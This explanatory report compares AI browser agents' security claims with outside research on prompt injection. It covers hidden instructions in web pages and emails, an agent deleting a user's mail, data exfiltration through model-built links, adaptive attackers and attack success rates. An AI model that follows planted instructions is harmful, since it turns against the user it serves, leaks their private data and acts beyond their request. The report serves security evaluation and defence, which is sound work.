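# Vendors' security claims for AI browser and computer-use agents, and what outside researchers found

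## Browser agents, prompt injection and what vendors promised at launch

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for the user. Given a recipe, for example, it can find a grocery shop, fill the cart and place the order. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer, including its files and programs. Both run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Opera have all released agents that work in a browser, in most cases inside accounts where the user is already logged in. These companies have also made public claims about how well their agents resist people who try to turn them against their users. Academics, independent programmers, security firms and makers of rival browsers have published findings relevant to those claims.

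The same model can control a browser or a whole computer. OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, ran on a model named Computer-Using Agent, which interprets screenshots and works a cursor and keyboard, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). This method isn't limited to browsers. In *Introducing Operator*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Operator's interface closely resembled a demonstration of computer use that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had released in October 2024. When OpenAI offered the model to outside developers in March 2025, it warned that a successful attack could do more damage if the model had access to a user's own operating system than if it had access only to a browser.

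### One harmless task

A user might have webmail open in one tab and ask the agent to summarise an article in another. The browser sends the model the user's request with the article's text or an image of the page. The model returns the next step, such as scrolling down, opening a link or writing the summary. The browser carries out that step and sends back the result, and this repeats until the summary is ready. Throughout the task, the agent can also open the user's mailbox, because the user's login works for the agent too.

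A stranger could plant instructions in the article page that the user never notices, perhaps in a reader's comment or in white text on a white background. The model reads them with everything else and may act on them, for example by opening the mailbox, looking for something of value and sending it to the stranger. In this attack, called prompt injection, text or images in content an agent processes make it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Sending a user's private data to someone not entitled to it is called data exfiltration.

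The theft required an agent that could access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. Willison named this combination "the lethal trifecta" in June 2025, in a series of posts that continued in October with *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. For example, an agent that reads hostile pages but has no logins gives an attacker little to steal.

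An email account meets all three conditions by itself, because it holds private messages, receives mail from anyone and can send mail out. A user who only asks an agent to tidy the inbox therefore meets every condition without visiting a strange website. Private information can also leave without a message being sent. Nathan Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, pointed out that a web address composed by the model can carry it away. Google therefore restricts such addresses to known public ones.

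Some attacks do harm without stealing anything. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes one of the company's own tests, in which a planted email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking the user to confirm. The attack required only untrusted content and an agent with the power to act. Anthropic reported that after it added new defences, Claude treated the same email as phishing.

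### Why older browser protections fall short

Browsers already have a strong defence against hostile websites in the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington's account of its researchers' 2026 study of seven AI browsers, and it applies even when one site is embedded in another, as an advertisement is. It lets people keep a bank account open beside a dubious page.

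The policy restricts websites but not the user, who may copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, and a browser agent acts in the user's place. Parker wrote that if an attacker gains control of an agent that can visit any site, the result is "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Site isolation is Chrome's practice of keeping websites apart from one another. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025), published nine days after OpenAI launched Atlas, called the change "a downgrade in browser security".

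Engineers can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty code, but they cannot fix prompt injection this way because no faulty line causes a model to follow planted instructions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, called prompt injection "a fundamental property of current LLM technology", arguing that models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data and that nobody can block the attacks as a class. George Chalhoub of University College London similarly told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, that some residual risk will always remain. Training can lower the odds that a model follows a planted instruction, but a reworded attack may still succeed.

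The same browser can have both ordinary software flaws and prompt injection vulnerabilities. *Comet*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists two reported problems with Perplexity's browser. One is a hidden programming interface that can run commands on the user's operating system. This is ordinary code that an engineer can remove. The other is a prompt injection vulnerability that Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* on behalf of Brave, which makes a competing browser. A vendor's announced fix for prompt injection may stop only one known attack.

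Because attacks succeed only some of the time, vendors report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a given test that achieved the attacker's aim. The figure depends heavily on the test. For Operator, OpenAI assembled 31 scenarios in which attacks had worked on earlier versions of the model. Attacks succeeded in 62% of them against the unprotected model, 47% against the model with only written instructions added, and 23% against the finished model. After reviewing the remaining failures by hand, OpenAI judged that only one was truly concerning and reported that a separate monitoring model caught it. These scenarios were fixed. An adaptive attacker, meaning a tester who changes the attack in response to the defence, might succeed much more often, and criminals have every reason to adapt. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since a motivated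 attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

### What vendors said on launch day

OpenAI released Operator to its US Pro subscribers on 23 January 2025. The agent worked in its own remote browser, which kept it somewhat separate from the user's everyday browsing. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said the agent would hand control back to users for passwords and payment details.

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. The main assurances in TechRepublic's report, *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’* (Johnivan, 2025), concerned privacy. Anthropic released its extension for the Chrome browser on 26 August (Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*), at first to 1,000 subscribers. When the Norwegian company Opera (2025) shipped its Neon browser on 30 September, it presented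 access to the user's logged-in session as an advantage, since nobody would have to share passwords with a cloud service. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a full browser with an agent mode on 21 October.

Microsoft and Google added agents to their existing browsers in stages. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) presented an assistant that could see across open tabs and promised that it would later use the customer's history and credentials, with permission. *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) then introduced Copilot Actions, which carries out multi-step tasks. Google launched Gemini in Chrome in May 2025 and extended it to all US desktop users with English settings on 18 September, as 9to5Google's *Gemini in Chrome* (2025) reported. It announced agentic features at the same time. MediaPost's *Google Adds Gemini To Chrome, AI Browsing Goes Mainstream* noted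 that users could stop a task at any moment and would approve the purchase at checkout. Google later brought those features to paying US subscribers as auto browse, which Parisa Tabriz announced in *The new era of browsing*.

| Launch | Product | Security statement | Warning about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI: "designed to detect and ignore prompt injections"; approval before orders and emails; a monitor that can pause the task | Yes, with the admission that "no system is flawless" |
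| 9 July 2025 | Comet | Johnivan reported local storage of data and the avoidance of personal information in training | None in Johnivan's report |
| 28 July 2025 | Copilot Mode in Edge | Microsoft: "the highest Microsoft standards of security, privacy and performance" | None |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Anthropic: permissions site by site; confirmation of high-risk actions; some categories of site blocked | Yes: "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed"; advice to avoid financial, legal and medical sites |
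| 18 September 2025 | Gemini in Chrome, wide US release | Google's Rick Osterloh, as 9to5Google quoted him: "keeping the speed, simplicity and safety of Chrome" | None in Osterloh's statement |
| 30 September 2025 | Opera Neon | Opera: the AI works within one task "without accessing information from everything else in your browser" | None |
| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI: the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or reach other apps; a logged-out mode limits its access | Yes: "our safeguards will not stop every attack" |
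| 23 October 2025 | Copilot Actions in Edge | Microsoft: "You're always in control"; visual cues while Copilot acts | None |
| After 8 December 2025 | Auto browse in Gemini in Chrome | Tabriz: "rigorous security standards"; a pause before purchases and social media posts | None in the launch post; Parker had described the threat on 8 December |

The broadest assurances in the table come from launch texts that do not mention prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic described the danger at greatest length and promised less. Some companies that did not mention it at launch discussed it elsewhere. In an October 2025 security post, Opera (2025) listed prompt injection and hijacking among the common threats to AI browsers. Parker called indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in content rather than in the user's own request, the "primary new threat facing all agentic browsers". Microsoft's marketing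 became bolder over the same months, and on 18 November it put the word "secure" in the headline of *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025).

OpenAI warned users of Atlas's agent mode of "some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards" and act as them on logged-in sites, in a message reproduced in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). The fullest statement came the next day, 22 October, in a post on X by Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer. He wrote that OpenAI's long-term goal was for people to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague, but that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and adversaries would spend heavily to exploit it. He said that for the launch OpenAI had attacked its own product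 extensively, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards and built systems to detect and block attacks. He advised users to keep the agent logged out unless the task needed an account, and to use the logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

Willison, who had complained that the launch post contained too little about the defences, welcomed the candour but objected to the advice. It leaves security decisions to the customer, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". The objection has force. Stuckey's example of a risky request was a broad instruction to go through the user's email and do whatever is needed, which is close to the use that companies advertise. In its October launch post, Microsoft suggested having Copilot go through an inbox and unsubscribe its owner from newsletters.

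### Five kinds of claim

Vendors' statements, at launch and since, fall into five kinds, and each calls for different evidence.

Some vendors give a measured attack success rate. Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on Claude for Chrome from 23.6% to 11.2%. To judge such a number, readers need to know who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt, and which protections were switched on.

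Isolation claims state that the agent cannot reach something, such as other tabs, the file system or websites unrelated to the task. Examples are Opera's description of Neon's tasks and OpenAI's assurance that the Atlas agent cannot reach other apps. These claims are the easiest to refute because they are absolute, so one demonstration that the agent crossed the stated boundary is enough. A single successful attack is little evidence against an attack success rate of 11%.

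The most common claims are about user control. On the Atlas help page, which Willison quoted at launch, OpenAI tells users "You're always in control" and explains that ChatGPT is "trained to ask before taking many important actions". "Always" refers to the user's ability to interrupt the agent, which will ask before many important actions but not necessarily all. Because the asking depends on training, it shares the model's weakness. In OpenAI's earlier test of Operator on 607 risky tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. That test covered the model's own mistakes and did not include an attacker trying to suppress the confirmation request.

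A vendor may also claim that it has fixed a flaw. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying of the problem Brave had reported, "This vulnerability is fixed." Repeating the original attack on the new version is a fair first test of a fix for a software flaw, but a poor one for a model's weakness, since close variants of the attack may still work.

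The last kind of claim is that the vendor stays ahead of attackers. Parker used almost those words about Chrome's automatic updates, and OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes a "rapid response loop" in which the company's own automated attacks prompt new defences. OpenAI had made an early version of this claim about Operator. After one testing session, it raised the share of injection attempts that Operator's monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. Checking such claims requires knowing when outsiders found an attack, when the vendor learned of it and when users received protection. Quick response also does not protect the first people an attack reaches, as Willison remarked of Stuckey's plans.

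### What it means for a claim to hold up

A vendor's security claim held up if it was true of the version shipping at the time and covered the failure that outsiders found. Perplexity may have stored all of Comet's data on the user's own machine, as reported, but local storage does not prevent an attacker from directing the agent to send data elsewhere.

Security claims and attacks need dates, because the products change quickly and an attack on one version shows little about a claim made for another. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025 and has since deprecated Atlas. Anthropic's extension at first asked users to approve high-risk actions. By the time Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available* in 2026, the extension approved by default any action that an automatic check classified as safe, though users could turn this off.

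OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack on Atlas, so a successful attack does not contradict it. But that warning does not excuse the more specific promise on its launch page, which said that the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". Willison tried an online bank the day after launch and found that Atlas carried on while he was in another application. The promise covered only certain sites, so that bank may not have been on the list. In that case, the promise was true but much narrower than most customers would suppose. Outsiders cannot test phrases such as Microsoft's "highest standards", because they name no behaviour to check.

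The findings also need some scrutiny. Brave competes with the browsers it examines and was building its own agent when it reported on Comet. The University of Washington study, which demonstrated an attack on Atlas and found conditions for similar attacks in three other products, was partly funded by Microsoft, which also sells an agent. These interests don't make the findings false, but they do make the vendor's reply, and any replication by someone without a commercial interest, better evidence of how serious a problem is than the finder's own description.

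## Published attack success rates and what they measure

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the first day of the pilot. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four AI developers in mid-2026 and found no comparable browser figure from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Anthropic's headline rate with safeguards on fell from 11.2% in August 2025 to 0.3% or lower at the Chrome extension's general release in 2026. The company changed the attacks, the attackers and the grading between these measurements, so the rates can't be compared directly.

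### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic reported that attack success for the August 2025 pilot fell from 23.6% to 11.2%, based on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic ran every test in the extension's autonomous mode, in which Claude acted without asking for most approvals. This was a harsher test than the default setting, but it didn't measure whether users' approvals would have stopped an attack.

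Anthropic also reported results on a smaller "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields and instructions in a tab's title. New safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic designed those safeguards with these attack types in mind and did not give the number of cases, so the 0% mostly shows that known attacks had stopped working.

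In November 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic switched to an automated adaptive attacker, which tried and combined many techniques known to work and had up to 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the August launch and 1.4% with new ones. Each figure rests on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which may come from only a few dozen environments. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

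The next test comes from the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model on 28 May 2026. Professional red-teamers (people hired to play the attacker) had ten tries at attacking the agent in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of tries succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them when the model was in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it acts. With thinking off and safeguards on, no try succeeded.

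Claude Opus 5 followed later in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode, a feature of products such as Claude Cowork, scans incoming content for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without those two protections, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

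Anthropic had retired the test it developed for the extension's pilot by the time of general release, because none of the test's attacks still worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the extra safeguards off. The replacement used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, and Anthropic also tested the older Opus 4.5 with it.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
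|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome at launch | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers, 129 environments, ten tries each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Later in 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| General release, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
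| General release, 2026 | Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0%, with current safeguards |
| General release, 2026 | Fable 5 | The same stronger attacks | Not stated | 0.3%, with current safeguards |

Some of these rates look inconsistent. Without safeguards, the attack success rate is 17.6% for Opus 4.5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, a much newer model, although each generation did better than the one before in the May 2026 results. The two rates probably come from different sets of attacks or different ways of counting.

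Anthropic's help article for the extension, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, puts the success rate against Opus 4.8 at under 0.08% on an internal test that combines known attack techniques. The red-teamers' rate against the same model, 0.5%, is at least six times as high. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but the kind of attacker is an obvious reason for the gap. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. The help article also warns that the risk is not zero and that new attacks may fall outside the company's tests.

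### How one model went from 1.4% to 16.7%

The Opus 4.5 results are the most informative in the series because Anthropic tested the same model twice. Both tests used the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time in the November 2025 test and 16.7% of the time in the 2026 test, about twelve times as often.

Three things changed between the tests. First, the attacks were stronger and came from people. Second, Anthropic replaced the model that grades each attempt, because the old one was no longer available, and added a manual review of successful attacks. The company reports that the new grading produces fewer false alarms, which would lower the rate, so it does not explain the rise. Third, Opus 4.5 ran with extended thinking in 2026 but without it in 2025. The effect of that change is harder to guess, because results for other models differ. Extended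 thinking made Opus 4.8 slightly easier to attack in the browser with safeguards on. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the opposite for Opus 4.6 operating a whole computer, where 17.8% of single attempts worked with extended thinking and 20.0% without it.

The 2026 test avoids all of these complications because it measured the model with and without the November safeguards, using the same attacks, grader and thinking mode. The safeguards lowered the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, stopping about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against the attacker of November 2025, the same generation of safeguards had stopped more than four in five. If they had been as effective in 2026, the success rate would have been about 3%. The success rate against the model without safeguards also rose, but it only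 roughly doubled. Most of the rise from 1.4% to 16.7% therefore came from the safeguards failing to detect the new attacks.

Two sets of Anthropic's safeguards have each done well on the test that Anthropic published alongside them and poorly on the next one. In August 2025, the earlier set, the launch safeguards, halved the attack success rate on Anthropic's own cases. Three months later, against the automated attacker, they reduced it by less than a quarter for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 13.8% to 10.7%) and by about a twentieth for Opus 4.5.

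This comparison may be biased against the old safeguards. Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers developed their attacks against an agent with similar safeguards running. If they did, they would have kept the attacks that got through, and the old safeguards would look worse than they were against attacks in general. However, real attackers also keep the attacks that work.

Like Opus 4.5's 1.4% in November 2025, Fable 5's 0.3% attack success rate measures how current safeguards perform against attacks that Anthropic already has. The company adds every attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. This is sensible engineering, but it tends to make a vendor's newest product perform better on the vendor's existing attacks than on new ones. Nobody can know yet how the 2026 safeguards will perform against attacks developed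 in 2027.

There is better evidence that the models themselves have improved. Without safeguards, the success rate of the same 2026 attacks fell from 17.6% against Opus 4.5 to 3.8% against Opus 5. Some of that gain may also come from familiarity, since Anthropic trains its models on planted instructions, but the gain does not depend on a filter that recognises a particular style of attack.

The way attacks are counted also affects these percentages. Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number that reached the model. Suppose testers plant 100 attacks, and the agent comes across 60 of them and follows 6. The rate is 10% by Anthropic's method and 6% if every planted attack counts. Anthropic's method is the better measure of resistance, because otherwise a clumsy agent that gave up before opening the hostile page would seem secure. However, it can make an agent look more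 dangerous than it is in use. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the newer models, but its rate was still the highest.

The other choice is to count every success equally, whether the agent adds a stray word to a document or forwards a mailbox. Anthropic reports that it checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and all were in low-severity scenarios. If so, the 0.3% rate overstates the immediate harm. Anthropic did not describe the cases, so readers cannot verify this.

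### What happens when an attacker tries again

A per-attempt success rate understates a persistent attacker's chance of succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, measured how often prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 as the number of attempts increased. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that the figure rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. The result after ten attempts is close to the 38% expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, but the result after a hundred is far below the expected 99%.

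The attempts were therefore not independent. Some targets are easy to compromise and others hardly ever are, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing one of the hard ones. If 37% of targets always resisted and each attempt on the other 63% succeeded 7.5% of the time, the overall success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would also fit, but any of them would have to include a large group of targets that resisted repeated attempts. This is fairly good news for vendors, because persistence alone does not defeat every target. However, the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets, and a user cannot tell which kind applies to the task at hand.

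In Anthropic's tests of computer use, the attack success rate also flattened with repeated attempts, though at a higher level. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so a single percentage for "Claude" would not show how much the rate varies with the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

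It also matters whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios. The 0.5% for Opus 4.8 is a share of attempts, or about six successes in 1,290 (ten tries in each of 129 environments). Attackers broke into fewer than 1% of the environments if all six successes were in the same one, but nearly 5% if each was in a different one. Anthropic's system card also gives the count by scenario, which VentureBeat describes as the harder measure. That count is more relevant to a user with one mailbox to protect.

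Attackers on the web can usually target many victims, so they do not need to keep trying one. If 10,000 agents each read a page with a planted instruction and the average success rate is 0.3%, the expected number of successes is 30. The outcomes would not be independent, because most planted texts would probably fail against nearly every copy of the same agent, while a few would succeed against many. An attacker can find those few by testing texts on their own account before publishing any.

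### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can establish

The count of zero successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a range of true success rates, although The Decoder's headline suggested that Anthropic might have solved prompt injection in browsers. If attacks succeed in a share p of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in 129 is (1 − p)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. By the usual statistical standard, the result therefore rules out true rates above roughly 2.3%, but not lower ones. With a true rate of 1%, a test of this size would still record no successes more than one time in four, and with a rate of 0.3%, about two times in three.

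More attempts per scenario narrow the range only a little, because Gray Swan's results show that repeated attempts on one target are not independent. Ten failed attacks on one well-defended page provide much less information than one failed attack on each of ten different pages. If the testers had ten tries in each scenario, as with Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 withstood 1,290 attempts. The upper limit would fall to about 0.23% per attempt if those attempts were independent.

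These calculations also assume that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what users will meet. Anthropic assembled them, and no method exists for drawing a random sample of future attacks. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty when it launched the pilot: "Internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse". Its retired test illustrates the problem, since three models score 0% on it and it can no longer be used to compare them.

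Anthropic also published a nonzero result for Opus 5, from Gray Swan's general test of indirect prompt injection. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of the models shown, ahead of Mythos 5 at 2.6% and Fable 5 at 2.8%. The zero result therefore applies to one combination of model, product and safeguards. VentureBeat pointed out that companies using Anthropic's models through its API do not get the browser product's safeguards. For them, the relevant figure for Opus 5 is closer to 3.7%.

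These rates measure what an agent does with hostile content, assuming the code around the model works as intended. They don't cover ordinary software flaws, several of which outsiders have found in the Claude extension.

### What the other vendors publish

OpenAI's 23% figure for Operator in January 2025 measured browsing, but its later figures cover something broader or narrower. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI tested prompt injection only through the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services, using attacks it already knew. It reported a robustness score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.998 for the previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking. These scores imply failure rates of 3.7% and 0.2%, so the newer model failed about eighteen times as often. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI did not present the change as a step backwards. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card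 for Opus 4.8 that the model did worse than its predecessor in a coding test.

OpenAI's more recent tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in figures dated 3 August 2026, attacks planted in content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of that model. The attacks could arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or the output of other tools. Because the figures average over all these routes, they don't show how an agent performs in a browser, where some routes are absent and others are always present.

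OpenAI also reported that only about 0.05% of "direct" attacks worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct attack, as OpenAI defines it, the user tries to override instructions that rank above the user's own. This rate looks better than the one for indirect attacks, but it has little bearing on browser agents, because the victim of a hijacked browser is the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported the same split for OpenAI's next model on 7 October: 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The second figure means that 2.87% of attacks in content succeeded, an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% if OpenAI kept the test the same.

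Google has described its defences in more detail than their results. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date and announced a white paper on how it had achieved this. Google separately listed the layers of defence around the model, including classifiers for planted content, the removal of suspicious links and user confirmations. For Gemini 3, VentureBeat found that Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and gave improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute attack success rate. A relative improvement is of little use without a starting point, because a halved rate could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%.

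Other companies' tests give some idea of that starting point. The digest of the Mythos Preview system card reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with a hundred attempts succeeded up to 75.6% of the time against Gemini models and 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 gave rates as high as 92% for a group of rivals that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. These comparisons call for some caution because Anthropic published them and came out ahead, though an outside firm built the benchmark. They also cover models without the protections that Google builds into Chrome, so they do not give an attack rate for Gemini in Chrome.

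Microsoft's launch posts for Copilot Mode in Edge included no attack success rate. In late 2025, Perplexity released a detection model called BrowseSafe and a set of test pages. Scores on these pages measure how well a filter recognises planted instructions, not how often Comet as a whole would obey an instruction that the filter missed. Meta, whose models others can download and run, tested its protective software on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks, and reported that attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75%. Anyone can repeat a test on a public benchmark, unlike a test in Anthropic's private environments. But attackers and developers can both study a public benchmark, so a good score becomes weaker evidence as the benchmark ages.

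Each of these companies uses a different measure, so customers cannot use the published rates to rank their browsers. OpenAI's 97.13% is a rate of successful defences, while Anthropic's 0.3% is a rate of successful attacks. The tests also differed in the attacks used, the routes those attacks took and the protections in place. Both figures are for models that have since been superseded. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents. The older rates do not carry over to the newer models. The jump in OpenAI's connector failures between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows that a new model can be worse.

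### Tests that outsiders designed

Gray Swan's benchmark grew out of a public contest that the firm ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks against 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules, but nearly every agent broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

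The organisers equipped the models with tools and rules for the contest. Anthropic's system card lists the resulting benchmark under tool use, separately from the company's own tests with adaptive attackers. The results are therefore evidence about the models inside browser agents rather than the agents that customers install, which have additional protections and weaknesses.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its own rules). Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in an online competition did better still. The twelve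 were research defences, not shipped browsers, so the 90% figure does not apply to Atlas or Claude in Chrome. But the results show that a vendor's low attack success rate means little if the attacker was not allowed to adapt. Anthropic's experience with its November 2025 safeguards was a milder case of the same problem.

*MUZZLE* (2026), an academic study, automated this kind of adaptation for web agents. Its system observes an agent at work, identifies where on a page planted text is most likely to influence it, and revises its attacks based on the results. The study reported 37 new attacks across four web applications, including some that began in one application and did their damage in another. The tests ran in a closed environment, again without a vendor's full set of safeguards. A count of attacks shows that such weaknesses exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary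 user would encounter one.

VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Promptfoo, an outside company that makes tools for testing AI systems, had also found that persistence helps attackers. Its jailbreak success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, and a web page usually cannot hold a conversation with an agent, but a hostile website can show an agent one page after another.

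These outside tests mostly examined models or experimental agents, whereas Anthropic's lowest figures come from a finished product with every safeguard running. A high rate in an outside test does not refute a low rate from the vendor. The product itself is hard for outsiders to test because the vendor can change it during the test and may block accounts that appear to be attacking it. The vendor can run thousands of attempts on a fixed version, but it also chooses the attacks, grades the results and decides which to publish.

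## Claims of isolation between websites, and between the agent and the outside

Isolation should limit the damage once an attacker has fooled the model. A theft succeeds only if the model follows the planted instruction and the software around it lets the data reach the attacker. A sound boundary blocks the theft even when the model is fooled, so the model's weakness matters much less. Without a boundary, users have only the model's resistance to rely on.

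Vendors make two kinds of isolation claim. One is that the agent will not carry one website's data to another, as Opera claimed for Neon. The other is that an agent working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code and handling files, cannot send data to outsiders. Both claims rely on ordinary code, not the model's training, to enforce the limit.

### What seven browsers let their agents read

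For the University of Washington study *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) ran one set of tests on seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. Each test page stated a different fact about the animals that a fictional Alice likes, and some pages embedded a second page from another domain. If an agent's answer included an animal named only in the embedded page, the agent had read content that the same-origin policy bars the outer page from reading. When an agent declined a request, the researchers repeated it at least three times in fresh chats. If any attempt succeeded, they recorded the agent as able to do the task.

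| Product | Read content embedded from another site | Read another site's tab | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only after switching to agent mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, once auto browse arrived |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
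| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except in password fields |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The researchers completed a theft only on Atlas in agent mode. They placed the attack in text on a web page, and it sent content from a different site to a server they controlled. A page could steal from a site embedded in it, and an embedded site could also steal from the page around it. The second case is more worrying because many sensitive sites refuse to be embedded in other pages, while ads are embedded in pages of all kinds.

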